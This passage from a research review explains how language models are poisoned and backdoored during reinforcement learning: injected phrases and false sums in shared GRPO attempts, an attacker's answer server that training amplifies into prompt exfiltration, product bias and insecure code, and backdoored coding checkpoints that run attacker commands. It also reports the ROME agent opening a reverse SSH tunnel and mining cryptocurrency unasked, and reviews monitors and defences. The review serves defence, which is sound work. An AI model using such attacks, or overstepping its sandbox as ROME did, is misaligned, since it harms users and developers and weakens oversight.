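| 6 of 12 | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 12 | +0.58 | 0.43 |
| 12 of 12 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker in vertical sharing therefore does best to submit six poisoned successes and six deliberate failures. In horizontal sharing, the advantage of each poisoned attempt depends on how many of the honest participants' nine attempts also succeed. It is +1.73 if none succeed, +1.00 if three do, and zero if all nine do. The attack is therefore strongest early in training and on hard tasks, when honest attempts usually fail.

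### What the honest models learned

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to solve school mathematics problems or to write short programs that answer mathematical questions. One of the four participants was malicious. The researchers repeated each experiment five times, and the table shows how the attacks changed the honest participants' models.

| What the attacker added | Result |
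|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | In almost 100% of responses after about 40 rounds |
| The false sum 2 + 2 = 5 | In about 90% of responses that added or multiplied 2 and 2 |
| Calls to an unnecessary code library | In over 50% of responses |
| Long but correct reasoning | Responses more than doubled in length |

The false sum suits vertical sharing because the attacker has to pick out the few problems in the dataset that involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The models became much less accurate on these problems but did about as well as before on others, so an overall test score might not reveal the attack. The irrelevant phrase would be obvious to anyone who read a few responses.

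The library contained only harmless arithmetic functions, but its owner could add malicious code in a later update. The models sometimes called functions that the library didn't have, which the researchers counted as failures. Longer responses do no harm by themselves but make the model slower and more expensive to run.

Once the honest models pick up the content, they put it in their own attempts, which the other participants then learn from. Amico and colleagues saw the correct answer format spread in the same way. They rewarded models for using it in early experiments, but soon dropped the reward because the format spread through the network almost immediately without it.

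Most attacks took longer to succeed on models with 3 billion parameters, as one would expect if these models solved more tasks by themselves, but the attack with long responses worked much better on them. None of the experiments involved a large model or a network with many participants. In a large network, an attacker would need many machines or accounts to supply a quarter of the attempts.

### Checking how probable an attempt is

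Defences designed for shared gradients look for unusual numbers, so they don't work directly on text. Rejecting attempts with unusually high rewards would also remove the rare honest successes that a model needs early in training. Blagoev and colleagues tried the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference copy, with weights of 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty barely weakened the attack, and it also slowed honest learning.

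The first defence works when all participants have the same model. The receiver runs each incoming attempt through its own copy and checks whether the model could have chosen every token under the agreed settings. This is much faster than generating the attempt again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

In the first version of the paper, this check caught 100% of attempts with the irrelevant phrase but only 21.5% with the false sum. A small model sometimes writes 5 after "2 + 2 =" even without poisoning, so the check has to allow it. Any poisoned attempts that get through also make the false sum more probable, which would make later ones harder to catch.

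The check doesn't work when participants have different models, because an honest attempt by one model can have a very low probability under another. To make it work, a receiver would need an up-to-date copy of every participant's model. In Amico's network, participants deliberately learn from attempts that their own models would be unlikely to write, since these attempts may contain ideas their models haven't found.

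### Asking another model to judge

The second defence works with any mix of models. A separate language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, checks each attempt for errors and irrelevant material, then accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the attempt, the reward becomes zero.

The judge accepted 3.75% of attempts with the irrelevant phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum. It also accepted only 74.75% of honest attempts, which slows learning. (In the first version of the paper, it blocked 91.7% and 95.2% of the two kinds of poisoned attempts.)

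Even a few poisoned attempts that the judge misses can matter, because GRPO compares the attempts in a group. If the judge's errors were independent, about 11% of groups that started with three attempts containing the phrase would still have at least one after screening. If one gets through and all the honest attempts fail, the combined effect falls only from 0.43 to 0.28, even though the judge has removed two-thirds of the poisoned attempts.

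The judge also has to be good at the task already, which may not be possible when the aim is to train a model better than existing ones. Blagoev and colleagues tried using the model being trained as its own judge, but it learned to accept everything. Accepting a correct attempt brought a reward whether or not the attempt was poisoned, and the model received no separate reward for judging well. An attacker might also add text that persuades a judge to accept an attempt, but the researchers did not test this.

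The July 2026 version of the paper concludes that the two defences prevent every attack except the one that uses long responses. A long, correct solution contains no errors for a judge to find, and each of its tokens can be one the model might plausibly have chosen. A length penalty might help, but it would also discourage long reasoning on problems that need it.

### Fixing the random choices

A stricter check also controls the random choices in an attempt. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, which it can do by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. If the trainer fixes these random numbers in advance, it can work out which token an honest participant should have chosen.

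Suppose the model gives 5 a probability of 3% after "2 + 2 =". The ordinary probability check may accept 5 every time, but if the random numbers used for sampling are fixed, 5 is the correct choice only about 3% of the time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 98% of tokens match when two machines use the same random numbers. The rest differ because the machines round their calculations slightly differently. Checking with fixed random numbers should also catch responses that an attacker has lengthened, because continuing past the point where the model would have stopped causes a mismatch.

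INTELLECT-2 used a different check that required participants to send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the record doesn't prove the model chose the words. An attacker could write any text, run the correct model on it and send a genuine record. INTELLECT-2 also looked for unusual patterns in the token probabilities to catch participants who used a smaller model, but a short phrase inserted by an attacker into a long response might not change the pattern much.

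Fanucci and El Hassani go further. At each position, their trainer reinforces the token its own model would have chosen with the fixed random numbers, instead of the participant's token. If an attacker writes 2 + 2 = 5, the trainer's model will usually choose 4, so the attempt's positive advantage would reinforce the correct sum. The participant's text is still the context for later tokens.

They used this method to train a 9-billion-parameter model from 22 October to 2 November 2026, on a network that pays anyone whose attempts pass its checks. Blagoev and colleagues had written that they knew of no active system that paid participants. Attempts came from 161 accounts, and the trainer replaced 1.21% of the tokens. The model improved on all eight benchmarks. Early in the run, the checks stopped a faulty or dishonest participant, some of whose attempts matched the trainer's choices on only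 about 58% of the tokens where the model was uncertain. The run did not test deliberate poisoning under controlled conditions.

The network accepts participants who use older versions of the model or less precise arithmetic, so its checks have to tolerate some mismatches. An attempt can pass with up to 10% of its uncertain tokens wrong, provided none is too far from the trainer's choice. Fanucci and El Hassani acknowledge that they can't guarantee they'll detect an attacker who stays within these limits. Participants can also work out the random numbers for a whole attempt in advance, so they could choose early words that lead to the later ones they want. They could also generate a group of attempts honestly, withhold it if they don't like the result, and lose only the payment.

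## Outside services that an agent uses during training

A developer who generates every attempt on trusted machines can still train on text that outsiders wrote. An agent that learns to use a computer runs commands, opens web pages and calls outside services during training, and whoever runs those services controls what they return.

### How outside text gets into an attempt

*Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's report on a coding agent called ROME, describes training the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and programs. The agent writes an action, such as a command, and the sandbox runs it and returns the output. The agent reads this output before writing its next action.

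An attempt contains the agent's words and the text that its tools returned. Training usually adjusts only the probabilities of the agent's own words. Returned text can still influence what the agent learns, because a useful reply raises the reward, which reinforces the request that led to it. If the agent copies part of the reply into its answer, training reinforces the copied words too.

### A server with the right answers

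In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Chen Lai and colleagues use both effects in an attack. The attacker first plants a few examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. In these examples, the model sends the user's question to the attacker's server and uses the reply in its answer. The fine-tuned model contacts the server in no more than 0.2% of attempts, so it looks normal. The developer then trains it with GRPO on clean tasks with accurate scoring.

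The server returns correct answers. In the experiments, it stored the answers to every question used in training and testing, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was available for anything else. Attempts that use the server therefore tend to score better than those in which the model works alone.

Suppose the model solves 44% of problems by itself and all of them with the server's help. If one attempt in a group of four uses the server, that attempt's advantage depends on how many of the other three succeed.

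| Other attempts that succeed | Probability | Advantage of the attempt that used the server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 17.6% | +1.73 |
| 1 of 3 | 41.4% | +1.00 |
| 2 of 3 | 32.5% | +0.58 |
| 3 of 3 | 8.5% | 0 |

The average is +0.91 for the attempt that used the server and −0.30 for each of the others. Lai and colleagues measured a peak of about 0.9 in one of their runs. As with Guo's attack, a better checker wouldn't help. Unlike Guo's, this attack needs no poisoned tasks, because the server is useful for ordinary ones.

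The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. During reinforcement learning, use of the server rose from 0–0.2% to 40–98% on training tasks and to 13–30% on questions from two unfamiliar datasets. Haiku reached 98% on training tasks in the main experiment but only 40–65% in three repeat runs.

Qwen's accuracy on the unfamiliar questions rose from about 10% to 30%, while its use of the server on them rose to about 20%. The server also had the answers to these questions, so Qwen's use of it could account for the entire improvement.

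Each request contains the whole prompt, including any standing instructions from the developer. The attacker can therefore collect the developer's tasks during training and users' questions after release.

In a stealthier version, the planted examples contact the server only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger is an ordinary phrase from public training datasets, so it is likely to appear in the developer's own tasks, where reinforcement learning can strengthen the model's response to it. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen's use of the server rose from about 1% to 30% in 220 steps with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Haiku reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it, which a developer could notice by reading a sample of ordinary answers.

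### A slow start and a sudden rise

In the main experiment without a trigger, Qwen's use of the server did not visibly change for 144 training steps, then rose steeply and was close to 100% by step 300. Haiku's use began to rise as early as step 40.

As with Guo's poisoned tasks, training can reinforce the behaviour only when the model happens to show it, so the behaviour increases slowly at first and then faster. The table shows another Qwen run, in which the model initially used the server in about 2% of attempts.

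| Training step | Attempts that used the server | Accuracy on training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.2% | 51.6% |
| 48 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| 64 | 28.1% | 57.8% |
| 80 | 53.1% | 79.7% |
| 96 | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| 144 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

Between steps 32 and 80, use of the server roughly doubled every 16 steps. At that pace, a model that started at 0.1% would need 96 steps to reach 6.4%, but only 48 more to pass 50%. Each step of Qwen's training included 64 attempts, so at a rate of 0.1%, about 94% of steps would include no contact with the server at all. (The paper gives the rate as exactly 0% for the first 144 steps of the main run. But it also shows attempts that used the server pulling ahead from about step 80, so there must have been a few.)

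Accuracy rose as the agent used the server more, and Lai and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the server's answers rather than to better reasoning. A developer who watched only the scores would think the training was going well.

The attack failed when the planted habit was too weak. The researchers gave a second Qwen model a smaller share of planted examples and trained it for the same 600 steps, but its use of the server did not grow. It is unclear how many examples an attacker needs. For attacks with a trigger, the paper reports 30 and 40–45 examples for Qwen and 9 for Haiku. For attacks without one, it reports about 3,000 for Qwen, although one successful run used 500. It also reports that planted examples made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data, but it gives 2% as the share in the failed run and calls this the lower rate.

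### Habits that remain without the server

The server's replies can also change the model's behavior when it doesn't contact the server. Lai and colleagues added to the server's correct answers a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a brand of 3D printer, and a request that the model copy it. Qwen did so, and training then reinforced the advertisement along with the answer, as it did with the irrelevant phrases in Blagoev's experiments.

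The researchers then tested Qwen on 103 questions about 3D printers that were not among its training tasks. It mentioned Bambu Lab in 7% of its answers at the start of training and in 68% by step 380. Mentions of Creality, the brand it had originally preferred, fell from 64% to 21%. The preference for Bambu Lab was now part of the model, so it would remain even if the attacker switched off the server.

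In another test, the server added an example of insecure code to its answers. The table shows how often the models then wrote code with the same weakness in response to 300 new programming requests. This test gives clearer evidence because the researchers excluded every response in which the model contacted the server.

| Model | Planted examples | Insecure code before reinforcement learning | Insecure code afterwards |
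|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 6% | 72% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | 30 | 10% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | 50 | 12% | 22% |

Without planted examples, Qwen never contacted the server and its code did not get worse. The effect on Nemotron was much smaller, perhaps partly because it had fewer planted examples.

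Haiku refused to copy the advertisement and replied that the text looked like an attempt to make it promote a product. But it kept using the server, so the attacker could still collect prompts. Lai and colleagues credit Haiku's safety training for the refusal, but warn that it might not block other kinds of bias. They tested the insecure code only on Qwen and Nemotron.

### Corrupted demonstrations

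An outside service can also corrupt the attempts that a teacher model records for a smaller model to copy. *Malice in Agentland* describes a customer-service test in which the attacker controlled one of the teacher's tools and used its output to instruct the teacher to send customers' personal details to an outside server. The teacher did so in 200 of about 4,000 recorded attempts.

After it was trained to imitate these records, the smaller model followed the same instruction in 100% of test tasks, up from 17%. In a web-browsing test, where 2.3% of the records were corrupted, the rate rose from 41% to 92%. The planted instruction was also the trigger in these tests, so the training made the model more vulnerable to an attack that already worked some of the time.

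The smaller model also completed 44% of its ordinary customer-service tasks, compared with 23% before any fine-tuning. Because the comparison is with an untuned model, the rise doesn't mean that corrupted records are better than clean ones.

Filters left too many corrupted examples in the data. On the web-browsing records, the best of four safety models flagged 69% of the corrupted examples and none of the clean ones, but it missed nearly 400 corrupted examples. In a related test, 225 were enough to have some effect. On the customer-service records, the model that caught the most corrupted examples caught only 21% of them and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones.

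The researchers also trained a similar backdoored model with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack still worked 99.6% of the time. None of the tasks contained the trigger, so the model, like the backdoored Atari agents, did not unlearn its response. In Lai's experiments, by contrast, the planted behaviour occurred during training and earned higher rewards. Planted behaviour that lowers the reward should become rarer if it occurs during training, and in some other experiments clean training has removed it.

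### The supply chain of coding agents

Developers rarely build every part of an agent themselves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets as parts that an attacker could tamper with. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Many developers start from one that someone else has published, and they can't read it line by line as they could a program.

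Datasets and checkpoints are also the two routes of attack in Microsoft's report on coding agents, by Minnich and colleagues. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three contributors with that report, describes an attack in which someone publishes a backdoored coding model for others to download. The model works normally until it reads a file containing the trigger. It then issues a harmful command, which the software around the model carries out with the user's permissions.

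The attacker first planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, which made the models worse at coding. The attacker then used a short run of GRPO on clean tasks to recover the lost coding ability. The table shows the results for a backdoor that lets the attacker spy on the user's commands. The coding scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems.

| Measure | Model size | Original model | After planting the backdoor | After GRPO |
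|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 4 billion parameters | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| Coding score | 9 billion parameters | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| Attack success rate | 4 billion parameters | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Attack success rate | 9 billion parameters | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

GRPO barely changed the attack's success rate. Syros and colleagues conclude that GRPO restored most or all of the lost coding ability, but for the larger model this holds only if tasks that ran out of time are excluded. On a second coding test, the smaller model scored 35.6% after GRPO, compared with 31.0% for the original, so users might choose the backdoored version for its performance.

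The attack also worked in coding programs that the attacker had not used to create the training examples, succeeding 74–77% of the time in one and 37–63% in another.

This attack would be difficult for someone who can only slip a few examples into another person's dataset. The backdoor never worked on unfamiliar software projects when there were at most 10% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, and the main experiments used 25% and 50%. Those amounts are realistic only for someone who controls the fine-tuning and publishes the resulting model.

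The models also mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before they acted on it. When the researchers left these mentions out of the training examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 0–1%. A monitor that reads the reasoning might therefore catch this backdoor, although Syros and colleagues cite other attacks in which the reasoning looks harmless.

Further fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor from a downloaded model. In *Malice in Agentland*, a backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. A detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model flagged every triggered case, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks because the examples used to set its normal range differed from the tasks it was tested on.

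### Behaviour that developers missed without an attack

ROME's developers discovered during training that the agent was doing things nobody had asked for. *Let It Flow* reports that the first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which had detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong security setting or a break-in.

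The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that they matched attempts in which the agent had used tools and run code. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer send commands back in. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop this. The agent had also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

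None of this was necessary for the tasks. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, but doesn't show that attempts that included it earned higher rewards, so it is unclear whether training encouraged the behaviour or the agent found it by chance while exploring. The training records contained the evidence, but the team found it only after a firewall alarm.

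OpenAI had a less harmful problem in which the reward was clearly involved. Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for "Nerdy", an optional personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a reward intended to encourage this style gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other responses to the same task.

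Responses given under the Nerdy instructions made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without those instructions, much as Qwen's preference for Bambu Lab spread to questions it answered without the server. Some of the models' responses then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. A preference planted by an attacker could pass from one model to the next in the same way.

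Lai and colleagues write that this problem went unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention to it. But OpenAI says its staff measured a 175% rise in the use of "goblin" in November 2025 and did not find it especially alarming. They identified the cause only after GPT-5.4, when users and employees noticed a larger increase. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding assistant to suppress the habit.

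### Reviewing tool use

Standard safety monitors are poor at finding an attack like Lai's. The researchers ran Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, on a 1% sample of Haiku's training attempts (409 in all). It flagged 13 attempts, none of which had contacted the server. They then asked Claude Haiku to look for unauthorised actions and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 attempts, only one of which had contacted the server.

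The paper doesn't report how many of the 409 attempts used the server, so we can't tell what share the monitors missed. The reviewer was also a small model. Lai and colleagues think someone looking for unusual tool calls would probably find the attack, and a simple list of the addresses the agent contacts might be enough. An unknown server that appears in most attempts would be hard to overlook. If the attack used a trigger, the server would appear less often but would still be on the list.

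Developers need to check the model's calls throughout training, because a review in the first 100 steps of Qwen's main run would have found few or none. When they find unauthorised requests, they can set the reward for those attempts to zero, as Xiaomi does with cheating, so that the model learns to avoid the server.

A developer could also test the finished model without a network connection. If its accuracy drops sharply on questions that need no outside information, it has probably learned to get the answers over the network.

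### Restricting the network

The attack works only if the agent can reach the server during training. In Lai's set-up, the environment ignored a request that got no reply within 30 seconds, so contacting a blocked server would bring no extra reward. The researchers did not test blocking the server, which should prevent the sudden rise but might not remove the weak tendency that the planted examples created, so the released model could still contact the server occasionally.

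Many agents need some network access to install software or search the web, and developers can limit that access to a list of approved addresses. The system that manages ROME's sandboxes can set separate network rules for each sandbox, but ROME's traffic still crossed a boundary that the team had assumed was in place. Developers therefore have to test such rules and monitor the traffic.

An approved site can also carry text from outsiders, such as a product review or a software description. Simulated services avoid this problem because the developer controls every reply. For some of ROME's training data, the team built an online shop from real product catalogues, along with simulated file and billing systems. However, an agent that has practised only on simulated services may be less prepared for real ones.

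## How the exposure differs from supervised learning

In both supervised and reinforcement learning, anyone who can change the training data can change the model. But a supervised learner learns from examples that already exist, while a reinforcement learning agent learns mostly from its own attempts, which makes some attacks harder and others much easier.

### The two objectives

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* gives both training objectives. Here E[…] means an average, and ~ shows where the data come from.

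Supervised fine-tuning: minimise E[ −log π(y | x) ], with (x, y) ~ D

Reinforcement learning: maximise E[ r(x, y) ], with x ~ X and y ~ π(· | x)

In supervised fine-tuning, D is a fixed dataset of prompts x and responses y, and training makes those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, only the prompts come from outside, from a collection X. The policy π writes the responses, so every update to the policy also changes the data for the next update. (PPO and GRPO usually subtract the penalty for moving away from a reference model.)

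Suppose a model shows an unwanted behaviour with probability p = σ(z), where z measures the strength of the model's tendency towards it. Training on a supervised example of the behaviour raises z in proportion to 1 − p. In reinforcement learning, if an attempt earns 1 with the behaviour and 0 without it, the average reward is p. Its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p), the same expression as for the dishonest user's votes.

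| Current probability of the behaviour | Push from a supervised example | Average push from an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |

If the model shows a behaviour with probability p, an attempt reinforces it on average p times as strongly as a supervised example does. This is because the model has to show the behaviour before training can reinforce it. GRPO narrows the gap by giving rare successes a larger advantage. When the model shows the behaviour 1% of the time, using groups of eight attempts raises the average push from 0.0099 to about 0.026, but a supervised example still has about 38 times the effect. Once the behaviour is common, the two methods reinforce it about equally.

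### One false value

Because an agent's choices determine what data it collects, a single false reward can also mislead it permanently. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options, one that gives a reward of 1.0 and one that gives 0.5. It tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher estimated reward. If an attacker changes the reward for trying the better option from 1.0 to 0, the estimates are 0 and 0.5. The agent then keeps taking the worse option and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

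A false value does much less harm to a learner with a fixed dataset, because the learner's estimate of an option doesn't affect how much data it has about that option. If the dataset has 100 correct values of 1 for the first option and one false 0, the average is 100/101, or about 0.99.

The agent recovers if it keeps exploring. If it picks at random one time in ten, it tries the first option, which is the better one, on 5% of steps. After two correct rewards, its estimate for that option is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and it switches. On average this takes 40 steps, over which the agent loses about 19 points of reward.

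Exploration helps less against an attacker who keeps falsifying rewards. To hold the estimate for the first option below 0.5, the attacker has to falsify just over half of that option's rewards. The agent tries that option on only 5% of steps, so this is about 2.5% of all rewards. In a fixed dataset with equal numbers of records for the two options, the attacker would have to falsify just over 25% of the records to do the same.

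A language model explores by choosing words at random according to the probabilities it assigns them, so it has no fixed minimum rate of exploration. If training has lowered the probability of a good approach to 0.1%, a group of eight attempts includes it only 0.8% of the time.

### What makes an agent harder to poison

An attacker who can write a supervised training example can write the exact response they want the model to learn. In reinforcement learning, the attacker usually has to make the agent produce that response or wait until it does. The main exceptions are attackers who can rewrite stored attempts or supply attempts from their own machines.

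Attackers also have to act before they know what data will follow. Sun and colleagues give an example in which an attacker wants to lower an agent's total reward. One of the agent's two actions gives a smaller immediate reward, so a short-sighted attacker steers the agent towards it. But that action leads to a state with a much higher reward, so the attack helps the agent. In their experiments, random tampering also sometimes improved learning.

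Because the attacker may tamper in only some rounds, their own attack, VA2C-P, separates the question of when to tamper from the question of how. In every round, the attacker takes these steps:

1. They watch the agent's real states, actions and rewards, and use them to train a network that estimates the agent's future reward.
2. They work out the change to the data that would most reduce this reward after the next update.
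3. They calculate the agent's next policy with and without the change, and measure how far apart the two policies are.
4. They make the change only if this difference is large compared with those in earlier rounds. With 30 attacks left and 100 rounds to go, for example, it has to be in the top 30%.

The attacker's one advantage over the agent here is that they see the true rewards before altering them. But they plan only one update ahead because they can't know the later data.

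Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four policy gradient methods and five control tasks. It lowered rewards more than random tampering did, and choosing the rounds carefully beat choosing them at random in almost every test. An attacker who knew the agent's learning algorithm but couldn't see its policy, and so had to imitate it, did less damage.

How much the attacker knows about later data also depends on where in the training process they intervene. Rathbun and colleagues distinguish "inner loop" attacks, which alter data while the agent is acting, from "outer loop" attacks, which edit the agent's stored data afterwards. An attacker who tampers with a simulator has to make each change before seeing what follows, whereas one using the outer-loop attacks SleeperNets or Q-Incept can see the later data first.

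### What gives the attacker more room

An agent's data has more parts to falsify than a supervised example does. Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who could alter states, actions or rewards, choosing the most vulnerable in each round. This attacker did significantly better than one who always altered the same part.

A false reward also affects earlier decisions because it changes the return of every action that came before it, whereas a false label in supervised learning changes one term of an average. In the two-state example, the agent made the wrong choice even though every reward at that point was correct. Suppose an attempt has 100 steps, the discount factor is 0.99 and the attacker adds 1 to the last reward. The return of the last action rises by 1 and that of the first by 0.37. Across all 100 actions, the increases total about 63.

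In GRPO, a false score instead changes the advantage of every attempt in the group. If one attempt in four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If an attacker makes a wrong attempt count as correct, both get +1.00, and the two remaining attempts fall to −1.00. The false score therefore rewards a failure and also weakens the reinforcement of the real success.

### The same backdoor planted in different ways

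Guo and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLVR by using each to plant a backdoor that makes Qwen2.5-3B comply with harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates with the trigger present. The unfamiliar requests involve harmful tool use and harmful code, and the last two columns give the rates under two backdoor defences.

| Training | Requests like those in training | Unfamiliar requests | With CleanGen | With CROW |
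|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.9% | 21.7% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| SFT, 50 poisoned examples | 67.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% | 16.0% |
| SFT, 200 poisoned examples | 78.8% | 38.9% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| RLVR, 200 poisoned tasks | 68.9% | 81.9% | 57.0% | 61.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed only a quarter as many poisoned items to reach about the same success rate on familiar requests. The real difference is probably larger, because during reinforcement learning the model attempted each poisoned task 40 times, eight on each of five passes through the data. RLHF was the hardest to poison, which is expected because the attacker has to mislead a reward model first.

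But the backdoor from RLVR worked far better on unfamiliar requests and was harder to remove. Guo and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to memorise particular responses, while RLVR reinforces many kinds of harmful answer that the model can already give. The RLVR backdoor also left less evidence, since the model's score for safe answers without the trigger fell by 1.5 points, compared with 8.1 points with 200 supervised examples. These figures come from one small model, so the differences may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

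### How much poison supervised training needs

Pretraining also uses the supervised objective, with the next word of existing text as the desired output. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents as models and datasets grow. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

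The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

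Guo's poisoned tasks follow the same pattern, but when strangers contribute attempts to the same group, the effect depends instead on the share of attempts that are poisoned. Blagoev and colleagues point out that one malicious machine in four has the same effect as two in eight. An attacker therefore needs more machines in a larger network. Their analysis suggests that poisoning a fifth of the attempts in a group should be enough.

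Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained them to carry out tasks by typing commands, using clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. The backdoor makes the finished agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

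The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One is a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other is a company's name in a file path, which can occur in a user's own request. The table shows how often the finished agents ran the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
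| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% figure. An attacker may still get many tries if the agent has many users.

The later stages did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

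These results come from documents that state the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. Sample conversations that showed an assistant running the command had a rate of only 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the documents. The researchers suggest that clean training can easily replace a learned pattern of response but doesn't correct a false belief.

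This attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, in a test with the rare characters, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, with a single training run at each level. The full 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents of the same length. The number of documents an attacker needs may stay nearly constant as the dataset grows, but it clearly depends on the behaviour and on what training follows.

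### Poisoning two stages at once

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, clean training removed the planted behaviour. The experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. When they added a trigger to 90 of these refusal examples (2% of the refusals, or 0.4% of the dataset) and replaced the responses with harmful ones, the models complied with over 90% of triggered requests.

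They then trained the models on preferences from the same dataset of harmful and harmless responses that Rando and Tramèr used. With clean preferences, both DPO and PPO reduced the attack's success rate to near zero. False preferences alone also had little effect with PPO, even at a rate of 5%. A developer who tested either attack alone would conclude that it was harmless, which the researchers call the "single-attacker illusion".

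Combining the two attacks caused PPO to produce models that complied with triggered requests. The combination failed only on the smallest model, even when 10% of the preferences were false. However, the caption to one chart of successful combined attacks lists this model, so either the caption or the text must be wrong. When 5% of the preferences were false, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals was enough to make Llama's answers to triggered requests clearly more harmful.

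Both attacks are necessary because poisoned fine-tuning supplies harmful answers that would otherwise rarely come up during PPO, and the false reward then preserves them.

With DPO, the attacks add to each other instead, because the harmful answers are already in the preference data. The table shows results for the smallest model.

| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Preferences poisoned | Attack success rate after DPO |
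|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers treat poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs as equal in budget to poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples, but the two datasets differ in size. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 preference pairs, the unsplit attack takes about 640 false pairs, while the split one takes about 425 false pairs and 22 fine-tuning examples. Splitting the poison is therefore more efficient than their comparison suggests.

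Two attackers would probably not help each other in this way unless they agreed on a trigger. When each stage had its own trigger, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect after PPO and the preference trigger had almost none. With DPO, the preference trigger worked well alone, and adding the fine-tuning trigger changed little.

The paper also concludes that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Its main experiments don't show this, because the false preferences were present from the start of the second stage, so the backdoor had never gone away. The three-stage experiment is a better test, because clean DPO came between the poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model. In that experiment, the false rewards could not bring the backdoor back.

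### Why clean training removes some behaviour and strengthens other

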